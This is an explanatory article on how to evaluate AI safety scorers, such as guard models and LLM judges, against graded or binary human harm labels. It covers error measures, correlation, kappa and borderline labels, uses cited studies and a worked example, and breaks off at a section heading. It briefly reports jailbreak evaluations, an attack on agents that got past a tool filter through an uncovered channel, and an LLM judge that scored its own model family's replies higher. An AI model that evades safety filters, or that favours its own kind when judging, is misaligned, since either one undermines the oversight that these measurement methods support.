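# Metrics for graded and binary safety judgements: error, correlation, AUC and the treatment of borderline labels

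## Graded labels, binary labels and three example scorers

A safety scorer is a program that reads a text and returns a number for how unsafe it is. AI developers use scorers to block harmful requests and replies, filter training data and grade models in tests. Some scorers are guard models, which are language models trained for moderation. Others are LLM judges, which are general-purpose large language models (LLMs) given the text and an instruction to rate it. A scorer can also be a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while it processes a text.

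Before relying on a scorer, a developer has to compare its output with more trusted judgements, usually human ones. These reference judgements are often graded, such as a harm rating of 6 out of 10 or seven of twelve raters calling a reply unsafe. Mean absolute error (MAE) measures how far the scores are from the reference. Rank correlation measures how closely the two agree on the order of the texts. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate safe texts from unsafe ones, which requires someone to first divide the reference judgements into those two classes. Calibration measures whether the scores match the actual proportions of unsafe texts, so that about 70% of the texts scored 0.7 are unsafe. The same scorer can rank first on one of these measures and last on another, largely because of the texts in the middle of the scale.

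### Labels, scores and two different cuts

An item is the prompt, reply or whole conversation being judged. Each item has a reference label y and a score s from the scorer. A graded label has more than two ordered values, and all graded labels here are rescaled to run from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The rescaled label is the rating minus the lowest value on the original scale, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest values. For example, a rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes (4 − 1)/(7 − 1) = 0.5.

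A moderation system must eventually block a reply or let it through, so someone has to turn numbers into a yes or a no. This can be done to the reference label y or to the system's score s. The label cut is the value of y that divides the reference labels into safe and unsafe. The decision threshold is the value of s above which the system flags an item.

Suppose a reply has a label of y = 0.45 and a score of s = 0.70, and the label cut and decision threshold are both 0.5. The reference verdict is "safe" but the system flags the reply, so this is a false alarm. Raising the decision threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm because the system no longer flags the reply. Lowering the label cut to 0.4 also removes it, but does so by changing the reference verdict to "unsafe", which makes the flag correct.

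Research on Civil Comments, an archive of comments under news articles with the votes of crowd raters, has used both a label cut and a decision threshold. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic, which is a label cut at 0.5. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges score items from 0 to 9 on classification tasks, including Civil Comments, and set the decision threshold at 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1 this threshold is also 0.5, so it is easy to confuse with the label cut. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a framework in which several LLMs rate medical answers, has a threshold of 0.4 for critical harm that can be either, depending on its use. It is a decision threshold when someone tests the jury, but a label cut when someone uses the jury's ratings as the reference for another scorer.

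*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) formalises the relation between graded and binary labels. Each item has a true severity V that cannot be observed directly. The binary reference U equals 1 when V is above some threshold T, and 0 otherwise. Trained raters who follow written guidelines assign U directly. When a crowd rates items from 0 to K instead, the researcher has to choose a cutoff from 1 to K to turn the ratings into U.

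Reducing graded labels to binary ones discards information, sometimes the information that matters most. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) reports on AI agents under attack, with and without a filter on the tools they may use. With the filter, the share of successful attacks, a binary measure, fell to zero, but one episode (2%) still reached level 4 on a severity scale through a channel the filter did not cover. Without the filter, the worst episodes reached level 6.

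### Where graded labels come from

One source of graded labels is a policy that defines degrees of harm. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents such a policy for 11 topics, including weapons, self-harm and privacy invasion, and a guard model trained on it. Each topic has a level 0 for safe replies and four levels of increasing severity. To show why degrees matter, the paper gives the example of a user who asks how to build a bomb. The reply might be a refusal, a discussion of why bombings are illegal and wrong, a general outline of the process, a step-by-step guide, or a guide with links to materials and encouragement to use them. For privacy invasion, an educational account of data breaches is level 1, and general or fictional information about hacking is level 2. Detailed instructions, or a real person's social security number, are level 3. Level 4 covers replies that endorse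 the invasion and give actionable instructions, or that reveal real political or commercial secrets. On the common scale, the five levels become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Written definitions of the levels do not settle where to put the cut between safe and unsafe. Yin and colleagues count level 1 as unsafe in their own test set, but their guard model did worse on other benchmarks when they added level 1 replies to the training data. They suggest this may be because other policies treat such replies as safe. They left level 1 out of the binary training data for replies. A policy can therefore support a cut just above 0, which makes level 1 unsafe, or just above 0.25, which makes it safe.

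A person or an LLM can also rate harm directly with a number. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), an LLM judge rates medical advice from 0 to 5, using fixed examples as a guide. "Stop your insulin" is an example of a 5, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse is an example of a 1. A reply's overall rating is its highest rating in any risk category, not the sum, because the paper treats severity as ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Rescaling the ratings to the range from 0 to 1 still assumes equal steps between them, and this assumption affects any calculation that subtracts one label from another.

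Human experts find it hard to agree on a single harm rating. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) asked three doctoral candidates to rate material on 173 dangerous scientific questions, with one overall harm score from 1 to 5 and separate ratings for how executable a reply was and how much new risk it added. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level), was 0.568 for the overall score, 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for new risk. Haste is unlikely to explain the lower agreement on the overall score, since each sample took nearly an hour and a half on average. Li and colleagues attribute it to the use of a single number, because a detailed recipe for something fairly harmless and a vague theory of something devastating can both get a middling score, and each expert decides privately how to weigh detail against consequence.

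Raters also use the same scale in different ways. Mishra and colleagues point out that some may use only its ends while others cluster their ratings around a few values. The LLM jurors in *No-Harm-Jury* also differed widely in how many distinct values they used, though all were given a continuous scale from 0 to 1. They differed in strictness too, so a 0.5 from one juror may not mean the same as a 0.5 from another. Gemma3-27B gave the highest average harm scores on all three medical datasets, and Ministral-14B was the most lenient overall.

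The remaining source is a vote, in which each rater says whether the item is unsafe and the label is the share who say yes. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes this for Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, where a comment that six of ten raters call toxic gets the label 0.6. The scale is coarse when there are few raters. In Civil Comments, 66% of the comments have four raters, so their labels can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The hate-speech data used in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) have about three annotators per item, and three yes-or-no votes cannot produce 0.5. By contrast, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports usable ratings from 104 people on each of 350 chatbot conversations. Models can vote in place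 of people. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), the agreement of three guard models yields five levels. Some guard models also give a middle verdict themselves, such as "controversial" or "needs caution".

### What a label of 0.5 can mean

A borderline label is one in the middle of the scale, whatever the reason for it. The meaning of the midpoint varies between written scales. On the 1-to-7 severity scale in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a 4 means meaningful harm from which the person can recover, such as a damaged credit record. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) rates possible medical actions from 1 to 9 by how appropriate they are. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the action is equivocal, and they carry no grade of harm. Severity increases towards both ends of this scale, because recommending a very bad action and omitting a very good one are both severe.

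Three different situations can produce the same label within a single dataset. Suppose ten raters score each reply from 0 to 4, and the label is their average score divided by 4.

- A reply explains in general terms how burglars open locks. All ten raters consider this moderately harmful and give it a 2. The label is 0.5.
- A reply makes a joke about a religious group. Five raters see nothing wrong and give it a 0; five find it hateful and give it a 4. The label is 0.5.
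- A reply says how much coke a person can safely have in one evening. The raters cannot tell whether the conversation is about cocaine or Coca-Cola, and all ten pick 2 for want of a better answer. The label is 0.5.

The raters agree that the lock reply is moderately harmful. They disagree about the joke, and none of them thinks it is moderately harmful. The coke reply could be harmless or seriously harmful, and one more line of the conversation would show which. Keeping the individual ratings would distinguish the joke by its spread, but it would not distinguish the lock reply from the coke reply, because each has ten identical ratings.

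If raters instead answer "unsafe", "safe" or "can't tell", and the label is the share who answer "unsafe", the labels can change even though the replies and the raters' opinions are the same. The lock reply moves to 1 if all ten raters regard moderate harm as unsafe, the joke stays at 0.5, and the coke reply drops to 0 because nobody called it unsafe. Something similar happens in Civil Comments, where raters could choose very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes how the binary coding merges the two toxic answers and counts "hard to say" as "not toxic". The label therefore no longer shows the degree of harm or a lack of context. Lack of context was probably common, since the raters saw each comment without the one it replied to.

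The coke example comes from the guidelines of Yin and colleagues, which tell annotators to rate a reply with several possible readings by the least severe one. The rule is clear and easy to apply, but the resulting labels don't distinguish items that no annotator could judge from items that all of them judged harmless.

DICES comes closest to separating the three situations. Its raters could answer "unsure", and did so in about 6% of the overall ratings. The published data include every individual vote, so disagreement is visible. Experts separately graded the degree of harm as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme, although "debatable" describes disagreement rather than an amount of harm. An expert also judged whether each conversation was safe, and disagreed with the raters' majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe. Setting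 binary labels by a cut at half the votes therefore favours the raters' judgement over the expert's, and this choice affects many of the labels.

Some disagreement between raters is error. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites Sandri and colleagues, who attribute disagreement to sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. They found that subjectivity was the main source in offensive-language data. But Aroyo and colleagues still removed 19 of their 123 raters for sloppiness, some because they finished suspiciously fast and others because they gave every conversation the same answer.

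### Why a probability of harm is not a degree of harm

Probability is how likely an item is to be unsafe, and severity is how harmful it is. If a policy forbids insults, a reply containing a mild insult breaks it with a probability of 1, but the severity is perhaps 0.25. Another reply recommends a dose of medicine that is correct for an adult but lethal for an infant, and there is a 0.3 chance that the patient is an infant. If that reply is harmful, its severity is 1. The insult therefore ranks higher by probability, and the dose ranks higher by severity. Multiplying probability by severity gives a third quantity, expected harm, which is 0.25 for the insult and 0.30 for the dose. This calculation makes sense only if the severity levels are more than ordinal.

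A share of votes is a type of probability score. According to *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a Perspective score of 0.8 means that around 80% of users would call the text toxic. Those users might all find it only slightly toxic. The name a product gives its score doesn't reliably show what it measures. AWS's *Score definitions*, the documentation for its Bedrock service, describes a "severity score" from 0 to 1 that in fact represents how closely a text matches the definition of a safety check. A trivial offence that clearly fits the definition could therefore score 1.

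A guard model's score should usually be treated as a probability too. Many such models answer "safe" or "unsafe", and their score is the probability they assign to "unsafe". Yin and colleagues compared this probability with their severity levels. For the guard model LlamaGuard3, the average probability did not rise steadily with severity and exceeded 0.9 at every level. LlamaGuard3 flagged only 10.2% of the harmful replies at level 1, so the average presumably covers only the replies it flagged. Even so, the result indicates that the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to the mild and grave replies it flags. Yin and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training, which rewards a correct "safe" or "unsafe" and contains nothing about degree.

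They also looked at 279 queries for which their test set holds several replies. The order by probability differed from the order by severity for 56 of these queries with LlamaGuard3, 70 with the guard model MD-Judge and 80 with their own BingoGuard. The orders matched for most queries, but random ordering would also be right half the time for a query with only two replies.

### Ten items and three scorers

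Readers can follow each measure by hand using an invented dataset of ten items. Four items have labels near the safe end, four have labels near the unsafe end, and two have borderline labels of 0.45 and 0.55. Three invented scorers, A, B and C, have scored all ten.

| Item | Label y | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
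| 3 | 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The labels could be severities or shares of votes. The arithmetic is the same either way, though the meaning of a result is not.

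Scorer A follows the formula s = 0.5 + y/2, which compresses the whole scale into the upper half. It ranks the items perfectly, but every score is too high. The excess is small for the most dangerous items and large for the safest. An operator using a decision threshold of 0.5 would flag all ten items. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would flag exactly the five whose labels are above 0.5.

Scorer B puts every item on the correct side of 0.5 but reverses the order within each side. The safest of the five safer items gets the highest score in its group, and the most dangerous of the other five gets the lowest score in its group. A moderator who reviewed the flagged items from the highest score down would therefore reach the most dangerous one last.

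Scorer C matches the labels exactly on eight items and swaps the scores of the two borderline ones. Those two scores are close to their labels but fall on the wrong side of 0.5. With the label cut and the decision threshold both at 0.5, C therefore raises one false alarm and misses one unsafe item. With both at 0.3, or both at 0.7, it makes no mistakes.

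## Error measures: how far the scores are from the labels

The most direct way to check a scorer against graded labels is to subtract each item's label from its score, which gives the error, s − y. The error is positive when the scorer rates the item as more unsafe than its label indicates, and negative when it rates the item as safer.

### Absolute error, squared error and bias

Researchers usually average the errors over all n items in one of these ways:

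- Mean absolute error ignores the sign: MAE = (1/n) Σ |s − y|.
- Mean squared error squares each error first: MSE = (1/n) Σ (s − y)².
- Signed bias keeps the sign: bias = (1/n) Σ (s − y).

Scorer A's errors range from 0.475 on the safest item to 0.025 on the most dangerous one. Its MAE is 0.25 and its bias is +0.25, which are equal in size because all its scores are too high. Scorer B has an MAE of 0.20 but a bias of 0, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A bias near zero therefore does not show how large the individual errors are.

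Squaring gives large errors more weight. If a scorer is off by 0.1 on each of ten items, its MAE is 0.1 and its MSE is 0.01. If it is off by 1 on one item and exact on the other nine, its MAE is still 0.1 but its MSE rises to 0.1. Rating one seriously harmful reply as harmless is usually worse than ten slight misjudgements, which is a reason to look at squared error in safety work.

Bias shows whether a scorer is generally too strict or too lenient. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine automatic evaluators with human ratings of 1,361 replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Five people rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how far the jailbreak had succeeded, and the label was the median rating, rescaled from 0 to 1. An evaluator that only searched for refusal phrases had a bias of +0.484, since many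 replies contained no refusal but were useless to an attacker. OpenAI's moderation API had a bias of −0.161, so it was too lenient on average.

### Offset, spread and misordering

Squared error splits exactly into parts with different causes. Let μs and μy be the means of the scores and the labels, and σs and σy their standard deviations (dividing by n). Let r be Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the scores and labels lie on a rising straight line. Then

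MSE = (μs − μy)² + (σs − σy)² + 2σsσy(1 − r).

The derivation takes three steps:

1. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Applied to the errors, this gives MSE = (μs − μy)² + Var(s − y).
2. The variance of a difference is Var(s − y) = σs² + σy² − 2rσsσy.
3. Subtracting and adding 2σsσy turns the right-hand side into (σs − σy)² + 2σsσy(1 − r).

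The difference of means is the bias, and its square measures the error from scoring too high or too low overall. The difference of standard deviations shows whether the scorer spreads its scores too narrowly or too widely. Shifting or stretching the scale would not remove the remaining error, which arises mostly because the scorer has put items in the wrong order or spaced them unevenly.

For scorer A, the labels have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.340, while the scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.170. The scores are an increasing linear function of the labels, so r = 1 and the correlation term is 0. The offset contributes 0.25² = 0.0625 and the compression contributes 0.170² = 0.0289, for a total of 0.0914. None of A's error comes from misordering, and replacing each score s with 2s − 1 would remove the error entirely.

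Scorer B is the opposite case. Its ten scores are the same ten numbers as the labels in a different order, so the means and standard deviations match and its entire MSE of 0.068 comes from the correlation term. Moving every score about 29% of the way towards 0.5 would lower the MSE to 0.058, but no shift or stretch can correct the order.

A falling squared error is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is getting better at telling items apart. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) prove the same decomposition in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* and use it to explain why squared error often keeps falling during training although correlation stops improving early. The model can still reduce its error by adjusting the mean and spread of its predictions. They found this pattern on eight public datasets. MAE has no equally simple decomposition, so a researcher who reports only MAE cannot say how much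 of the error a change of scale would fix.

### How the mix of items changes the average

MAE averages the error over all items in the test set, and most items in a safety test set may be harmless. Suppose 95 safe items have the label 0 and five unsafe items have the label 1. One scorer gives every item a 0. Another gives the safe items 0.1 and the unsafe items 0.9.

| Scorer | MAE, all items | MAE, safe items | MAE, unsafe items | MSE, all items |
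|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The constant scorer has half the MAE of the other scorer, yet it misses every unsafe item, while the other separates the two groups perfectly. The better scorer has the lower MSE here, but MSE can also rank the two wrongly. If the second scorer gave 0.3 and 0.7 instead, it would still separate the groups perfectly, but its MSE would be 0.09, higher than the constant scorer's.

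Real evaluators show the same effect. In the comparison by Souly and colleagues, the moderation API had an MAE of 0.197 over all replies, about the same as the 0.205 of PAIR, an LLM prompted to rate violations of safety guidelines. On replies that the human raters had scored above 0, however, the API's MAE was 0.761 and PAIR's was 0.224. The API gave harmless replies an average score of 0.019. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the replies had a label of 0, and the API's low error on them kept its overall MAE low despite its large errors on the rest.

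The mix of items also makes MAE hard to compare across datasets. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tested three small LLMs as judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply complied with a harmful request. Their MAEs were between 0.165 and 0.191 on the human-labelled StrongREJECT replies, 21% of which were successful jailbreaks, and between 0.296 and 0.439 on replies from HarmBench, another jailbreak benchmark, 45% of which were successful.

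Two of the three judges, based on the models Qwen and Ministral, had MAEs of about 0.19 on the first set and 0.44 on the second. A judge that always answered "no" would get about 0.21 and 0.45, so these two were barely better. Davis and colleagues warn of this effect and also report F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the judge flags. On the StrongREJECT replies, F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 across the three judges, a far wider spread than in their MAEs.

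The evaluator prints the scorer's MAE beside the MAE of the best constant score on the same items, which is the median label. For the ten example items, a constant score of 0.5 has an MAE of 0.31. Scorer A's MAE of 0.25 is only modestly better, even though A ranks every item correctly.

Reporting MAE separately for bands of the label shows where the errors are. Scorer A has an MAE of 0.44 on the four safest items, 0.25 on the two borderline ones and 0.06 on the four most dangerous. Scorer B has 0.15, 0.40 and 0.15 on the same bands. An operator who mainly cares about dangerous replies would weigh these figures differently from one who wants few false alarms.

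Davis and colleagues report this kind of breakdown for their own evaluator, which reconstructs a request from the reply alone and checks whether the result matches the original request. Its MAE was at most 0.012 on three types of refusal, but 0.425 on substantive harmful replies and 0.519 on incomplete ones. They designed it to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss some jailbreaks, and an overall average would not show how much it misses.

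The errors for all the bands have to appear together, because a scorer that gives every item a 1 has no error on the most dangerous items. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases at the start of a reply comes close to doing this. In the same tests, it counted any reply without such a phrase as a successful jailbreak, so its MAE was 0 on incomplete harmful replies and 1 on incoherent ones.

### When the label is a yes or a no

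MAE can also favour an inaccurate score over an accurate one when the reference is a single yes or no and the score is a probability. Suppose that 30% of replies of a certain kind are unsafe, and nothing in the text shows which ones. The accurate score for each is 0.3. This score is off by 0.7 on the unsafe replies and by 0.3 on the safe ones, so the average absolute error is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A score of 0, which implies no risk at all, is off by 1 on the unsafe replies and exact on the others, so its average error is only 0.30.

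Squared error reverses the result. The score of 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the score of 0. Squared error against yes-or-no outcomes is called the Brier score.

The same happens at any probability other than 0.5. If the true probability is p and the scorer answers q, the expected absolute error is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

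Suppose a label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the score is q, between 0 and 1. The expected absolute error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 when p is below 0.5 and at q = 1 when p is above 0.5. The expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p.

The median minimises expected absolute error, and the mean minimises expected squared error. Raising an answer slightly brings it closer to every possible value above it and further from every value below, so it reduces expected absolute error until the two sides are equally likely, which happens at the median. For an outcome with a 30% chance of being 1 and a 70% chance of being 0, the median is 0.

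Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that absolute and squared error can rank forecasters differently, using a simulated asset price that is usually low but occasionally jumps. A "statistician" who knows the process forecasts the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The statistician could have reduced the absolute error to 0.86 by forecasting the median instead of the mean.

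Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean, and use a measure that suits it. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) applies the same reasoning to forecasts of violence and calls it incoherent to judge reported means by absolute error. When a guard model outputs a probability and the labels are single verdicts, squared error is therefore the better choice.

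MAE remains usable when the graded label is the target. For example, a score of 0.3 has no error against a vote share of 0.3. But the median again gives the lowest MAE when similar items have very different labels. Suppose a scorer cannot distinguish ten replies, six with a label of 0 and four with a label of 0.9. The single score with the lowest MAE is the median, 0, while the one with the lowest MSE is the mean, 0.36. A developer who chooses scorers by MAE would therefore favour one that gives all ten replies a score of 0, including the four serious ones.

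Taking the median of several raters' scores can have the same effect on the label. Souly and colleagues used five raters, so a reply that received the highest score from two raters and the lowest from three would have a label of 0.

### Errors counted in levels

A researcher can compute MAE in levels when the labels are ordered categories, such as the five severity levels in the policy of Yin and colleagues. Rating a level 3 reply as level 1 is then an error of 2. As with rescaled ratings, this assumes that the levels are equally spaced, and a different spacing can change which scorer has the lower error.

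Suppose one scorer mistakes three level 1 replies for level 0, another mistakes two level 4 replies for level 3, and both are otherwise perfect. Counted in levels, their total errors are 3 and 2, so the second scorer is better. If the five levels are instead given harm values of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27, which keep the same order, the first scorer's total is still 3 but the second's is 36. If the scale is only ordinal, it gives no grounds for choosing one set of values over the other.

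One alternative is to estimate the spacing from data, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does for reward models, which score replies by how much people would prefer them. Raters compare two replies using levels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Earlier methods assigned fixed numbers to these levels by hand, for example 3, 2, 1 and 0. The paper instead places the difference between the two replies' scores on a continuous scale and learns the thresholds between levels, so the levels can have different widths. These widths describe how raters use the words, not how much worse one level of harm is than another.

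Within-one-level accuracy is the share of items for which the predicted level is correct or next to the correct one. Afsharrad and colleagues report about 85% for their models. The measure doesn't depend on the numerical spacing between levels, but it is very lenient when there are few of them. On a three-level scale, a scorer that always answers with the middle level gets 100%. On a safety scale, the measure also counts a level 0 verdict on a level 1 reply as a success, although this may be the mistake that lets a harmful reply through.

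Quadratic weighted kappa compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Each pair of levels i and j gets a weight of (i − j)², so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Kappa is then

κ = 1 − (observed average weight) / (average weight expected by chance).

The chance value is the disagreement expected if the scorer's ratings were paired at random with the reference's, with each keeping its own share of items at every level. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. A constant scorer gets 0 whenever the labels vary, because random pairing leaves its disagreement unchanged. The scorer that always answers 0 therefore gets no credit for matching the 95 safe items.

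The numerator is simply the mean squared error in levels, so the earlier decomposition applies here too, and kappa can be written as

κ = 2rσsσy / [(μs − μy)² + σs² + σy²].

An offset or a mismatch in spread lowers quadratic weighted kappa even when the scores put the items in the right order. The formula gives 0.56 when applied directly to scorer A's scores. Kappa still assumes equal steps between levels, since it squares the differences between level numbers. It also depends on the mix of items, because the disagreement expected by chance is smaller when most labels are close together.

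### An LLM judge compared with experts

An LLM judge can put items in roughly the right order while its scores are far from those of human experts. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, examined both the order and the distance from expert scores in an evaluation of 12 commercial LLMs on chemical and biological risks. GPT-4o-mini judged everything except the multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge. Its scores ran from 0 to 100, the sum of four criteria worth 25 points each.

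The judge gave a defence score to dialogues from 298 scenarios, in which an automated attacker pressed a model over five rounds and adapted to its replies. A high defence score meant that the model had resisted well. The judge also gave a harm score to replies to 200 open-ended questions, excluding refusals and empty replies. This scale ran in the opposite direction, with a high score meaning that the content was more useful for causing harm.

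Three experts independently scored 50 of the dialogues and 50 of the replies without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores, was 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. The judge's rank correlation with the experts' average was 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, but its scores were on average 23.8 points too high for defence and 18.4 points too high for harm. These differences lower the intraclass correlation between the judge and the experts, which was only 0.51 on both scales.

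Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the judge's scores, because the offset changed with the item's severity. The table gives the median offset, in points, for each verdict reached by a majority of the experts.

| Experts' verdict | Defence score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

On both scales, the judge's scores were nearly right where the experts' scores would be high and much too high where they would be low. This is the same kind of compression as in scorer A, but its meaning depends on the direction of the scale. The judge rated unsafe dialogues as far safer than the experts did on one scale, and harmless replies as far more harmful on the other. A single average offset would not show that these errors are opposite.

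Jin and colleagues also tried a correction that maps the judge's harm scores to the experts' scale without reversing their order. It lowered the 12 models' average harm scores from between 69.3 and 78.0 to between 51.5 and 56.1, narrowing the gap between the highest and lowest from 8.6 points to 4.6. The ranking of the models changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the original and corrected scores.

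For these reasons, Jin and colleagues use the judge to rank models and make no claim about absolute risk. A 70 from the judge does not mean the same as a 70 from an expert, and a ten-point difference represents more or less harm depending on where it falls on the scale.

The model rankings are much better supported for defence than for harm. GPT-4o-mini's defence ranking of the 12 models correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from the average of five other LLM judges, but its harm ranking correlated at 0.78. It also scored replies from GPT models 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points above for other model families. All 12 models were within 8.6 points of each other on harm, so a difference of that size between families could change the ranking.

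## Correlation and rank agreement: whether the scores put items in the right order

Many uses of a safety scorer depend only on the order of its scores. A moderator with time for fifty replies a day reads the fifty with the highest scores, and a developer cleaning training data may delete the worst 1%. Neither needs a score of 0.7 to have a fixed meaning. Correlation and rank agreement suit these uses because they ignore errors of offset and scale, such as scorer A's.

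### Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and concordance

Pearson's r, the correlation in the breakdown of squared error, is the covariance of the scores and the labels divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1, when the points lie on a falling straight line, to 1. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so the lowest score becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on.

Kendall's tau compares items two at a time. A pair is concordant if the item with the higher label also has the higher score, and discordant if that item has the lower score. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties, tau = (C − D)/(C + D). Pairwise concordance, the share of pairs in the right order, is C/(C + D). *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that tau is then twice the concordance minus 1, so a tau of 0.5 means that three in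 four pairs are in the right order.

One formula covers all three correlations:

correlation = Σ ab / √(Σ a² · Σ b²)

The sums run over all pairs of items. For each pair, a is based on the difference between the two scores and b on the difference between the two labels. For Pearson's r, a and b are the plain differences. For Spearman's rho, they are differences in rank. For Kendall's tau, they are only the signs of the differences: +1, −1, or 0 for a tie. Pairs of items that are far apart therefore count more in r and rho, while all untied pairs count equally in tau.

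Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, leaves all four measures unchanged. Any other strictly increasing transformation leaves rho, tau and concordance unchanged but usually alters r. For example, a scorer that returned the cube of each label in the ten-item dataset would have a rho and tau of 1 but an r of 0.95. This matters for guard models because a researcher can use either the probability of "unsafe" or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the score, and the two give the same rho but different values of r.

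Rho and tau also do not change if the five severity levels are labelled 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 instead of 0 to 4. Unlike MAE, they do not require the levels to be equally spaced.

### Counting the pairs for scorer B

The ten items form 45 pairs. Scorer B ranks all five safer items below all five more dangerous ones, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 concordant pairs. It reverses the order within each group of five, and each group has 10 pairs, so 20 pairs are discordant. Tau is (25 − 20)/45 = 0.11.

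In each group, the items' ranks by score differ from their ranks by label by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 places, so the squared differences add up to 80 across the two groups. Without ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference in rank and n is the number of items. With 10 items, rho = 1 − 480/990 = 0.515.

| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
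| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.515 | 0.99 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Pairwise concordance | 100% | 56% | 98% |

B's rho is much higher than its tau because its mistakes involve items with similar ranks. When rho is calculated over pairs of items, the 25 concordant pairs add 525 to its numerator and the 20 discordant pairs subtract only 100, out of a maximum of 825. Rho is the better guide if confusing neighbours matters little, and tau is better if someone will use the scores to choose between similar replies.

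### Two clusters can look like a good ranking

Scorer B has an r of 0.71 across all ten items, but its r is −0.75 both within the five safer items and within the five more dangerous ones. The positive overall correlation comes entirely from the gap between the two groups.

Tighter clusters make the effect stronger. Suppose six replies have labels of 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, and a scorer reverses the order within each group of three. Pearson's r is 0.997, but rho is 0.54 and tau is 0.20.

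Rank correlations reduce this problem but do not remove it. In a large dataset with two tight clusters of equal size, a scorer that separates the clusters but orders the items within them at random has an r close to 1, a rho of about 0.75 and a tau of about 0.5. Safety test sets often contain mostly harmless and plainly harmful replies, so a scorer can reach a rho of 0.75 on such a set without being able to rank replies by harm within either group. Computing the correlation within each group would reveal this.

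*Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020) reports a comparison of automatic image quality scores with human judgements. The automatic scores levelled off among the better images and did not distinguish between them. Several methods still had a high r because the poor images dominated it, but their rho was much less favourable.

A single unusual item can have a similar effect. In an example from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), adding one point far from the others raised r to 0.99, while tau was 0.82. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) also found that, when automatic scores for machine translation were compared with human ratings, one very poor translation system could produce a high r regardless of how the scores and ratings were related among the other systems.

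### Correlation depends on the range of the labels

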